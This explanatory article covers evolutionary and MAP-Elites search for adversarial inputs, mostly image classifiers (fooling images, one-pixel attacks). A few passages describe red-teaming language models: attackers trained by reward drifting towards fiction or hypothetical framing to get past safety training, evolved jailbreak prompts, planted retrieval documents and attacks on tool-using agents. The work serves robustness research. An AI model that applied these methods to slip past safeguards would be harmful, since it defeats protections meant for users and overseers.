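# Evolutionary search for discovering adversarial attack families and model weaknesses

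## How evolutionary search finds inputs that make a model fail

In evolutionary search, a program starts with a set of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and keeps the better ones, then repeats the process. Researchers use it to find inputs on which a machine-learning model goes wrong. The candidates are images, sentences or road scenes, and they score higher the closer they bring the model to a mistake.

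Inputs used to make a model fail are called adversarial examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term for a modified input that stays close to the original, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. A broader definition suits evolutionary search better, covering any input that someone has chosen, altered or built from scratch to make a model fail. When the target is a language model, the adversarial example is called an adversarial prompt.

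Suppose a phone app names the animal in a photograph, and it labels a dog standing on snow "wolf". The photograph is an adversarial example if someone was looking for one that the app would mislabel.

### The attack as a maximisation problem

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, give the standard formula for an attack:

> maximise ℓ( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ in Δ

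Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer, f is the model and δ is the change the attacker makes. The loss ℓ grows as the model's output moves away from y. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the correct answer is "dog" and the app gives it a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.11, and if the probability falls to 0.10, the loss rises to about 2.30.

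The set Δ holds the allowed changes, which must leave the correct answer the same. Without this limit, the attacker could swap the dog for an actual wolf, and the app would be right. Δ could, for instance, cap how much each pixel's brightness can change.

Adding δ to x makes sense for pixels but not for sentences, and some attacks start from no particular input at all. A more general form covers these cases:

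> maximise F(z) over all z in Z

Z is the set of allowed inputs, and F is the fitness, the score the search tries to raise. Fitness can be the loss or a stand-in, such as the model's confidence in a wrong answer. For the app, Z could be every photograph a person would call a dog, and F could be the app's confidence in "wolf".

An attacker with full access to the model would normally use gradients. The gradient shows how fast the loss rises as each input number increases, so the attacker can repeatedly nudge all the pixels at once in the right directions. This works well on images because, as NIST notes, pixel values are continuous.

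Gradient-based attacks often face two obstacles. The first is that computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights as well as its outputs. Many deployed models offer only black-box access, where the attacker sends an input and gets back a label, a score or some text. The second is that text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. An attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent each word inside the model, but a small step along it usually produces numbers that match no word.

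Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate and a way to make new candidates, so the candidates can be sentences, documents, programs or sequences of actions. But each score takes at least one query to the target model, so two searches are comparable only at the same query budget.

The search also depends on how much information the score provides. If the model returns probabilities, the search can prefer a candidate at 0.30 to one at 0.20 long before either fools the model. If it returns only a label, all failed attempts score the same, so the search can't tell which are closer to succeeding. Dong and colleagues list attacks designed for label-only models, including SparseEvo and EvoIBA. Both require a candidate to fool the model already and score it by how little it differs from the original image. SparseEvo counts the altered pixels, while EvoIBA measures the overall distance.

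### The evolutionary loop

For the app, each candidate can be a list of settings, such as the brightness of the ground, the brightness of the dog's coat and the height of the camera, that a graphics program uses to render a photograph of a dog. The search then runs as follows.

1. **Initial population.** The program draws, say, 100 random lists of settings. It could also start from failures that someone already knows.
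2. **Scoring.** It renders each photograph, sends it to the app and records the confidence in "wolf" as the fitness.
3. **Selection.** It picks parents, with a bias towards the fitter candidates. One common rule is the tournament: draw two candidates at random and take the fitter.
4. **Variation.** It makes offspring. Mutation changes one parent, for instance by lowering the camera a little. Crossover combines several, taking the ground from one and the coat from another. For text, a language model can do the rewriting.
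5. **Replacement.** It scores the offspring and decides which old and new candidates survive, for instance the best 100 of all of them. Then it goes back to selection until the query budget runs out.

The loop uses fitness twice, to choose parents and to choose survivors. Both choices assume that random changes to good candidates lead to better ones (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). This assumption fails on "deceptive" problems, where the path to the best candidate passes through poor ones that selection discards.

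### Why a search for the best attack collapses onto one trick

The loop as it stands searches for a single best attack, and it usually ends with a population of near copies. Suppose one of 100 candidates is better than the rest, and tournaments of two fill each new generation, with no mutation. If copies of the best candidate make up a share p of the population, they win every tournament they enter, so their expected share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − p)². Starting from 1%, the formula gives about 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 27%, 47%, 72% and 92% over eight generations. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) defines the takeover time as the time the best solution needs to fill the population when selection acts alone. Here it is about ten generations, which leaves little time for a different, slower-starting attack to improve.

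Mutation does not reliably recover the kinds of candidates that selection has eliminated. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews proofs about a test problem with two equally good answers. Each candidate is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger, so all ones and all zeros are both optimal. A plain evolutionary algorithm with a small population (relative to n / log n) almost never finds both. If it reaches all zeros first, copies of that string replace the candidates that were still approaching all ones. The algorithm can then reach all ones only through a mutation that flips every bit at once, which has probability 1/nⁿ. For 30 bits, that is about one in 2 × 10⁴⁴.

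Forbidding exact duplicates does not help either, because strings that differ from the winner by one bit take over instead. Letting each offspring replace only its own parent does help, because a lineage on one hill can no longer displace a lineage on the other. With this rule, a population of μ candidates ends with both answers with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), or 99.8% for ten candidates.

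The same narrowing occurs in real problems. Mouret and Clune describe earlier work on evolved soft robots in which the published variety came from separate runs, while most of the robots within any one run looked alike. For language models, the clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning, a different method that trains an attacking model to earn more reward but applies the same pressure towards success alone. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, found the same word in 78% of the test inputs that such an attacker wrote. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, removed the part of the reward that favoured variety, and their prompt generator then produced a very narrow set of prompts.

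*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) followed the process over time, using an attacker that earned a reward of one for a successful attack and zero otherwise. Over three training runs, its success rate on the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the spread among its attacks on the same request fell by 37–39%. One group of attacks, which framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical, grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training.

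The collapse was only partial. Some of the measured loss of spread came from the attacks growing longer, because longer texts tend to sit closer together on Tava's measure. When attacks of similar length were compared, the loss fell to 28–32%. One of the three runs still ended with its successes divided among four groups.

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to break a model once, but it is a problem for an analyst who wants to know where the model is weak, because the search has used the whole query budget to find one failure.

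### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of fit candidates that differ from one another, rather than a single best candidate. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes the aim as finding the best possible performance in every region of a space of behaviours, with all regions counting equally. Mouret and Clune set out the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, in 2015, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) still calls it canonical.

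The user first chooses descriptors, which are measured properties that sort candidates by kind rather than quality. For the dog photographs, these could be the brightness of the ground and of the coat. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid, called the archive, with one cell for every combination of ranges. Each cell holds at most one candidate, called its elite, which is the fittest found so far for that combination.

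```
Input: G random starts, I evaluations in total
       f(x) = fitness of x,  b(x) = descriptors of x

archive ← empty grid

for i = 1 to I:
    if i ≤ G:
        x ← a random candidate
    else:
        parent ← the elite of a filled cell picked at random
        x ← variation(parent)      # mutation and/or crossover
    p    ← f(x)
    cell ← the cell that b(x) falls in
    if cell is empty, or its elite has fitness < p:
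        put x in cell, with fitness p
    else:
        discard x

return archive
```

Compared with the ordinary loop, two things have changed. Parents come from all filled cells with equal chance, however fit or unfit their elites are. And a new candidate competes only with the elite of its own cell, which is the same kind of protection that saved the second hill in Sudholt's example. (The published pseudocode requires a newcomer to be strictly fitter, although the comment beside that line also allows a tie. It rarely matters.)

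The search cannot simply visit the cells one by one. It can only change a candidate's settings and then check which cell the result falls in. The mapping from settings to cells is nearly trivial for the app, since two of the settings are themselves the descriptors, but nobody can write it down in advance for a robot's gait or for the way a language model responds to a prompt.

Spreading the search across many cells leaves less effort for each one, and the evidence in the original paper is mixed on how much this harms the results. In a task that evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm on every measure over 20 runs, including the fitness of the single best network. With simulated soft robots, it filled far more of the grid, but its best robot was not significantly faster than the conventional algorithm's. In the cells it filled,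 MAP-Elites also fell significantly further short of the best known results than the conventional algorithm did in its own, because it divided the same number of evaluations among many more cells. Mouret and Clune labelled all these data preliminary, and some of the robot runs had not finished.

### Six steps by hand

This example uses invented numbers and a two-by-two archive for the app. Ground and coat brightness both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as pale. Fitness is the app's confidence in "wolf". The search starts with two random inputs and then makes four mutations.

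| Step | Candidate | Ground, coat | Cell | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, random | 0.30, 0.70 | dark ground, pale coat | 0.20 | stored, cell was empty |
| 2 | B, random | 0.80, 0.60 | pale ground, pale coat | 0.55 | stored, cell was empty |
| 3 | C, from B with a darker coat | 0.80, 0.40 | pale ground, dark coat | 0.90 | stored, cell was empty |
| 4 | D, from B with darker ground and coat | 0.70, 0.45 | pale ground, dark coat | 0.70 | rejected, C has 0.90 |
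| 5 | E, from A with a lower camera | 0.30, 0.70 | dark ground, pale coat | 0.35 | replaces A |
| 6 | F, from C with a paler coat and a lower camera | 0.80, 0.55 | pale ground, pale coat | 0.80 | replaces B |

At step 4 the search discards D because it falls in the same cell as C, which scores higher. D's score of 0.70 is higher than those of the other two elites, A (0.20) and B (0.55). At step 5 the search stores E, even though it scores only half as much as D. An ordinary search that ranked all six candidates together and kept the top three would hold C, F and D, which are all on pale ground, and would have no record of what happens on dark ground.

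Another benefit is that a mediocre candidate in one cell can be the ancestor of a strong one in another. In step 6, the improvement in the cell for pale dogs on pale ground came from the elite of a different cell. Mouret and Clune traced ancestries in their neural-network task and found that most elites had parents from nearby in the grid, but lineages often extended a long way across it.

The final archive looks like this:

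| | Pale coat | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| **Pale ground** | F, 0.80 | C, 0.90 |
| **Dark ground** | E, 0.35 | empty |

Two numbers usually describe such a result. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a candidate, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The QD-score (QD for quality-diversity) is the sum of the fitness values over the filled cells:

> QD-score = 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.35 = 2.05

An empty cell adds nothing to the score. The score was 1.65 after step 3, stayed there when the search rejected D, and then rose to 1.80 and 2.05 as better elites replaced A and B. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) explains that the score can rise either because the search fills more cells or because it finds fitter elites for cells it has already filled. Which of these happened cannot be determined from the total alone.

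Coverage includes cells whose attacks fail. If the app answers "wolf" only when its confidence passes 0.5, then C and F are successful attacks and E is not. Coverage is 75%, but only half of the cells hold an attack that works. Pugh, Soros and Stanley saw a more extreme case when they evolved robots to drive through a maze. Most runs of MAP-Elites on their easiest maze scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of 1,024,000. Three runs filled all 1,024 cells but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many cells held robots that never got out of a dead end.

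Papers also compute these numbers differently. For coverage, Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, which they estimate by counting the cells that any run of any algorithm filled. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports coverage as a plain count, and rescales fitness to run from 0 to 1 before adding it up. If fitness in the archive above were rescaled using its own lowest and highest elites, the QD-score would be 1.82 instead of 2.05. Comparing QD-scores from different papers therefore means little unless the papers use the same grid and fitness scale.

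The empty cell is the hardest part of the archive to interpret. It is empty because none of the six evaluations produced a dark dog on dark ground, though such scenes do occur. In other problems, a cell can be empty because no candidate can land in it, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight. Longer runs make an empty cell or a weak elite more informative, but they never prove that the model is safe there, since the search isn't guaranteed to find the strongest attack.

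### Attacks, attack families and weaknesses

An archive is a collection of attacks, but an analyst usually wants something more general. Photograph C, a dark dog on snow that the app calls a wolf, is one attack. Suppose a pale dog on a white rug and a spotted dog on overexposed pavement also fool the app, and all three photographs work because of the pale ground. They form an attack family, a set of attacks that work in the same way. The weakness is the property of the model that makes the family work. In this case, the app treats pale ground as evidence of a wolf.

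Inputs in the same family can look very different to a person, as the rug and the pavement do. Conversely, two nearly identical photographs of a dog on snow could fool the app for different reasons, one because of the ground and the other because a low camera makes the dog look large. Knowing the family helps in fixing the app, because training it on many dogs on pale ground should make the whole family less effective, whereas teaching it the right label for photograph C may fix that photograph and few others.

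The cells of an archive don't correspond to families either. C and F are in different cells because their coats differ, but both stand on pale ground. F also has the low camera that raised the score between A and E, so it may exploit two weaknesses at once. The obvious check is to put grass under both dogs, change nothing else and see whether the confidence in "wolf" drops. Researchers have used several similar tests to decide whether attacks belong to the same family. Counting attacks that look different can't replace these tests because, as Tava points out, paraphrases can follow a single template and still be too dissimilar for an automatic measure to flag them as near-duplicates.

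### Current uses

The October 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues covers evolved inputs that fool image classifiers, speech recognisers and malware detectors. It also covers prompts that get past the safety training of language models, and planted documents that mislead systems which look up information before answering. Newer work attacks agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. T-MAP, for example, runs a version of MAP-Elites that judges each prompt by the sequence of tool calls it triggers. Defenders use evolutionary search to choose training examples, network designs and safeguards, and sometimes evolve attacks and defences against each other. The survey also includes systems that keep modifying their own memory, skills or workflows, where a bad change could persist into every later version. Dong and colleagues caution that an attack's success depends on how a study represents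 its candidates, the fitness function, the feedback from the model and the query budget, and that many studies change several of these at once. They call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box methods, because existing results make it hard to tell how much of an attack's success comes from the evolutionary search itself.

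## Evolved images that classifiers label with near certainty

In an early search with MAP-Elites, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that an image classifier labels "robin" or "starfish" with more than 99% confidence. They had hoped to evolve recognisable objects, and in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* they named the results fooling images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) classes the method as a false-positive attack because the classifier assigns an object label to an image in which people see no object.

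The team attacked two convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its top prediction is wrong 42.6% of the time.

### One elite for each class

The archive had one cell per class, ten for LeNet and 1,000 for AlexNet. An image's fitness in a cell was the network's confidence in that class. The program scored each mutated image for every class and replaced a cell's current elite whenever the new image scored higher for that class.

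A candidate therefore competes in every cell, whereas standard MAP-Elites assigns it to only one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a striped pattern scores 0.30 for "zebra" and 0.20 for "chain-link fence", and the current elites score 0.25 and 0.15. The pattern replaces both elites. AlexNet's confidences add up to 1, so no single image can score 0.99 in both classes, and the pattern's descendants must diverge for both cells to reach that score.

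### Pixels or a small drawing network

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, 784 for a digit and 196,608 for a colour image. Each value starts random and has a 10% chance of mutating, which halves every 1,000 generations. Neighbouring pixels change independently, so the images still look much like television static.

The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's x and y position and returns its colour. The program runs it once for every pixel. Its nodes apply functions such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell curve). A Gaussian of x gives the same value on both sides of the centre, which makes the image symmetrical, while a sine of y repeats down the image. If the brightness is sin(10y), the image has horizontal stripes, and a single mutation from 10 to 20 doubles their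 number. Evolution starts from networks with no hidden nodes and changes the weights, the nodes and the connections between them.

CPPNs can produce recognisable images. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred such images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked, and an ImageNet classifier's top label was often related to the name the breeder had given the image. The encoding alone therefore doesn't explain why the evolved images were unrecognisable.

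### The confidence reached, then and now

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence is 60.3% on real test photographs and 86.7% on those it labels correctly. A typical CPPN pattern scored about as high as a correctly labeled photograph. The direct encoding produced much lower confidence on AlexNet, though it still exceeded 99% for 45 classes.

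Images that fooled the network were hardest to evolve for the dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet has many dog and cat photographs, so the network may have learned these animals better. It also divides them into many breeds, and an image can score high for one breed only if it scores low for all the similar ones.

The gap between the encodings turns out to depend heavily on the query budget. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet and on two later networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simple hill-climber, which starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time and keeps the change if the confidence rises. These are the median confidences, with the average number of queries per class:

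| Search | Queries | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct, original budget | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Hill-climber | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

With the larger budget, the direct encoding caught up with the CPPN or nearly did so on all three networks. Newer designs were not reliably safer either, since ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with static. The hill-climber has no archive and no population, yet it had the highest median on two of the three networks while altering less than 4% of the pixels. So high confidence alone is poor evidence that evolutionary search was needed. (The medians hide some resistant classes. The hill-climber's mean on AlexNet was only 75.4%, well below the two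 extended evolutionary searches.)

What the archive does provide is a set of images from one search that an analyst can compare across classes.

### From the images to a weakness

Within a single run, closely related classes received similar images. One type of pattern scored high for three kinds of lizard and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Shared ancestry explains part of this similarity, because a pattern that wins one cell can spread to others. But it can only spread to classes for which the network also scores it highly, so the similarity is also evidence about the network. Separate runs found different patterns for the same groups, so there were several ways to fool AlexNet on each class.

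Many of the CPPN images repeated one element, such as the buttons of a remote control. This could have been a side effect of the encoding, which favours repetition. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the network again. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the score, even where a real object would never have so many. They inferred that the network responds to small and medium-sized features that distinguish a class, and much less to the overall structure of an object. For instance, the starfish image did not show a starfish, but it had the orange of one and the blue of water.

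A second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights gave 64% of the images the same label as the first, on average, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. But both networks were more than 99% confident in only 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on the labels of only 17% to 21% of the images. So the networks share some of the features that the search exploited, but the near certainty is mostly specific to the network that guided the search.

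When the search optimized the mean confidence of three networks with different designs, it still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

Adding the evolved images to LeNet's training data under a new label and retraining did not stop the search from finding new fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this process until they had 15 networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. Median confidence in newly evolved images dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network but was back at 99.15% for the last.

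The result was the opposite for AlexNet. After it was trained with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The team suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

In a follow-up test, the retrained AlexNet put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed a real object. Detecting that style blocks one attack family but may not remove the weakness the attacks exploit.

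Gupta and colleagues found that retraining gave much less protection. After it, the CPPN search still reached medians of 84.0% on AlexNet, 60.1% on ResNet-50 and 75.4% on ViT-B/16. The hill-climber, with three times its earlier budget, reached at least 97% on all three. Only the direct search on ResNet-50 fell sharply, from 79.5% to 2.6%. However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network, so the networks could reweight their existing features but not learn new ones. The 2014 experiment trained a network in full over ten days, so the two results are hard to compare.

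### Features or whole objects?

Later work supports the 2014 inference for the networks of that period. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the results, ignoring where each patch lies. They point out that such a model would give a higher "bike" score to five unconnected wheels than to a photograph of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five answers 87.6% of the time. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

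This proves that a network can do well on ImageNet without using whole objects, but not that ordinary networks work that way. Brendel and Bethge tested that more directly on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. They scrambled images to keep the local texture but destroy the overall shapes, and the network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts of an image.

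The inference does not hold equally for newer models. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images by arranging the same 16 square pieces in two ways, for example to show a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scored a point only if it named both correctly, which it can't do from the pieces alone. ResNet-50 scored on 17% of pairs and a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs on 24%. SigLIP, which has the same size and almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the ViT but was trained to match images with text, scored on 78%.

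Better use of shape may not prevent fooling, though. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) found single images that CLIP, another image-text model, matched strongly to many different captions, even though the images were unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions.

Experiments have tested whether people can match the evolved images to the labels that classifiers give them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a random alternative. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, made the alternatives harder. One image labelled "volcano" had a glowing orange curve, so they offered "lighter", "missile"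 and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Over ten such images, agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%.

I think this fits the 2014 account of the CPPN images quite well. People can see the orange curve, but it only narrows their answer to a group of objects, whereas the network assigns the image to one class out of 1,000. The account is harder to check for static. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static images that fooled AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people matched them to their labels no better than chance, so any class features they contain are not ones that people can recognise.

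Nguyen and colleagues suggested a deeper cause, which is that discriminative classifiers learn only p(y | x), the probability of each class y given an image x. They divide all possible images among their classes, including vast regions that contain no photographs, and can give a very high score to an image deep inside one of these regions. A generative model also estimates p(x), the probability of the image itself, so a system using one could disregard confident labels on improbable images.

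Generative models in 2014 could not handle ImageNet, but later ones can act as classifiers. Jaini and Clark (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found that a classifier based on the image generator Imagen favoured shape over texture 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that such classifiers also perform better when the test data differ from the training data. These findings are encouraging, but a classifier that only compares classes can still be fooled. If an image has probability 10⁻⁹ under "lizard" and 10⁻¹³ under "dog", and the two classes are equally common, the classifier labels it "lizard" with 99.99% confidence, even though the image is improbable under both. Preventing this requires checking p(x), the overall probability of the image.

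### Searching among realistic images

No camera will ever produce these images, which is a serious problem for anyone using them to study how a classifier fails on ordinary inputs. It matters much less when the concern is a deliberate attacker. Nguyen and colleagues mention, for example, patterns hidden in the background of a web page to mislead an image search engine.

To confine the search to realistic images, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*. A GAN trains an image generator to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. Here, the generator takes a class, such as "3", and a list of 80 or 100 numbers, and returns an image. The space of all such lists is called the latent space. The evolutionary search changes the numbers, and the classifier labels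 the resulting images.

They compared two fitness functions. With p₁ and p₂ as the classifier's two highest probabilities and pₖ as the probability of the requested class, these are:

> f₁ = 1 − p₁
>
> f₂ = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + 1 − pₖ

Suppose the generator draws a 3 and the classifier gives 0.50 to "9", 0.40 to "5" and 0.10 to "3". Then f₁ is 0.50 and f₂ is 1.80. If the classifier instead gives 0.98 to "9" and 0.01 each to "5" and "3", f₁ is 0.02 and f₂ is 1.02. Both functions give a higher score to a hesitant mistake than to a confident one, whereas the 2014 search favored confident mistakes.

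An image counted as an attack if the classifier's answer differed from the requested class. With f₂, 35% of all the digit images generated during the search were attacks, as were 75% of the images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. With f₁, the figures were 24% and 58%. A local search with the same number of evaluations also did well, but evolution with f₂ found 28% more attacks than the local search on digits and 36% more on CIFAR-10.

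The classifier made some mistakes with high confidence, even though the fitness functions didn't favour such mistakes. For the digit 3, f₂ produced 22,976 images that the classifier assigned to another digit with a probability above 0.9, and it labelled 73% of these "9". An analyst can see from this which classes the network confuses, but not which image feature is responsible.

The main doubt is whether the requested class is always the correct label. If the generator draws a bad 3 that really looks like a 9, the classifier is right to call it a 9, but the image still counts as an attack. The search can even favor such images, because f₂ rewards a low probability for "3" whatever the cause. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the images correctly, but they report no experiment with human judges, and there are millions of attacks.

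In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measure validity alongside diversity and the number of faults found. They studied truncation, which keeps the latent numbers closer to their average, where a generator tends to produce more typical images. Mixing the latent codes of different images, with a binary search to approach the classifier's decision boundary, exposed more faults than random truncation and gave more valid and more varied images.

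## Changing one pixel to find where an image is vulnerable

A search that changes a whole picture can show that a classifier fails, but it rarely shows which part of the picture caused the failure. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) instead used an evolutionary search that could change only one pixel of an ordinary photograph, to any colour. If the label changes, the position of that pixel shows exactly where the failure occurred.

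For a one-pixel attack, Δ in the general attack formula allows a change of any size, but to only one pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁰ possible changes per image, far too many to try them all.

### Differential evolution

The search used differential evolution, an algorithm for candidates that are lists of numbers. Here each candidate is a list of five: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The population starts with 400 random candidates. To make a child, the algorithm picks three candidates at random and adds part of the difference between two of them to the third:

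> child = z₁ + W × (z₂ − z₃)

Su and colleagues set W to 0.5. With invented numbers, one update looks like this:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| z₂ | 18 | 14 | 250 | 90 | 30 |
| z₃ | 10 | 18 | 150 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.5 × (z₂ − z₃) | 4 | −2 | 50 | 20 | −20 |
| Child | 16 | 18 | 250 | 60 | 40 |

In each generation, the algorithm makes one child for each of the 400 candidates in the population, and the child competes only with that candidate, called its parent. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the parent lowers the network's confidence in "cat" to 0.62. If the child lowers it to 0.48, it replaces the parent. If the parent had already lowered it to 0.40, the algorithm would discard the child, even if the child were better than most of the population. The search runs for up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

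The steps get smaller as the candidates move closer together. Early on, the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences between them are large and the children land far away. Once the candidates are all within two columns of each other, half the difference between any two is at most one column, so the search makes only fine adjustments.

(An earlier preprint of the paper prints a plus sign between z₂ and z₃. With a plus, the first children would land on average at the edge of the image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, who built on the attack, give the standard formula with a minus.)

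Su and colleagues expected competition between each child and its parent to keep the population diverse. A similar rule did so in Sudholt's example, but there each offspring was a mutated copy of the parent it could replace. Here the child may inherit nothing from its "parent", because Su and colleagues left out the crossover step that standard differential evolution uses to copy some of the parent's numbers into the child. Children built from candidates around one good pixel can therefore replace candidates elsewhere in the image.

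### How often one pixel was enough

In the main experiment, the team attacked three convolutional networks, using 500 images for each from Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10. They ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as vulnerable if any search succeeded. In the published version, an average of 67.97% of images were vulnerable, and the networks gave the wrong labels a mean confidence of 74.03%.

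| Network | Kaggle images, evolved pixel | Kaggle images, random pixels | Original CIFAR-10, evolved pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network (NiN) | 71.66% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The last column is the better measure of how often changing one pixel makes a correct classification wrong. On the original test set, the team attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The Kaggle images are noisier, and the sample included some that the network had already misclassified, with its wrong answer treated as the starting label.

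Random guessing did surprisingly well on two of the networks, so pixels that change the label must be common in those images. The advantage of evolutionary search over random guessing is harder to judge, because Su and colleagues state that both methods had 80,000 evaluations but also describe the random search as 100 attempts per image.

On ImageNet, the attack changed AlexNet's answer for 16.04% of images, with a mean confidence of only 22.91% in the new label. The query budget was the same as for CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet images had 50 times as many pixels.

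Some figures still in circulation come from the earlier preprint. It gives 72.85% for NiN, which makes its average 68.36%, but Su and colleagues later gave 71.66% for NiN. The preprint's abstract also gives an ImageNet success rate of 41.22% with a confidence of 5.52%, while its results table lists 16.04% and 22.91% respectively, the same as the published version.

Some pairs of classes were much easier to confuse than others. Changing one pixel often caused a cat to be classified as a dog, but rarely as a car. One photograph of a dog could be misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with a different one-pixel change for each.

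### Following the pixel through the network

Vargas and Su (2019) introduced propagation maps in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* to trace how one pixel in a thousand can outweigh all the others. Each convolutional layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps, that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Vargas and Su ran the original and the altered image through a ResNet and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. At each position they kept the largest difference across the filters, or in a second version the average difference. They repeated this for every layer, producing a series of maps that show the disturbance at each one.

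In a typical successful attack, the disturbance began as a small spot and grew. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and in places the difference was close to the largest value the original image had produced there.

Some of this spreading is built into the network. In a layer with 3-by-3 filters, one changed pixel can affect nine outputs. Those nine can affect 25 in the next layer, and after 16 such layers, a change in the middle of a 32-by-32 image can affect every position. The strength of the disturbance is therefore more informative than its extent.

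Even the strength of the disturbance didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. One failed attack faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer, as expected. Another reached that layer at full strength and cut the network's confidence in the right answer from 99% to 52%. A third looked much the same on the map, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were very similar, except that the failures tended to lie farther from the centre of the image. So a strong disturbance in the last layer does not explain why the label changes. The maps show how large the disturbance is, but not whether it favours another class.

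### Moving the pixel to its neighbours

Vargas and Su also tested whether the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and, after each success, applied the same pixel change somewhere else in the original image without searching again.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
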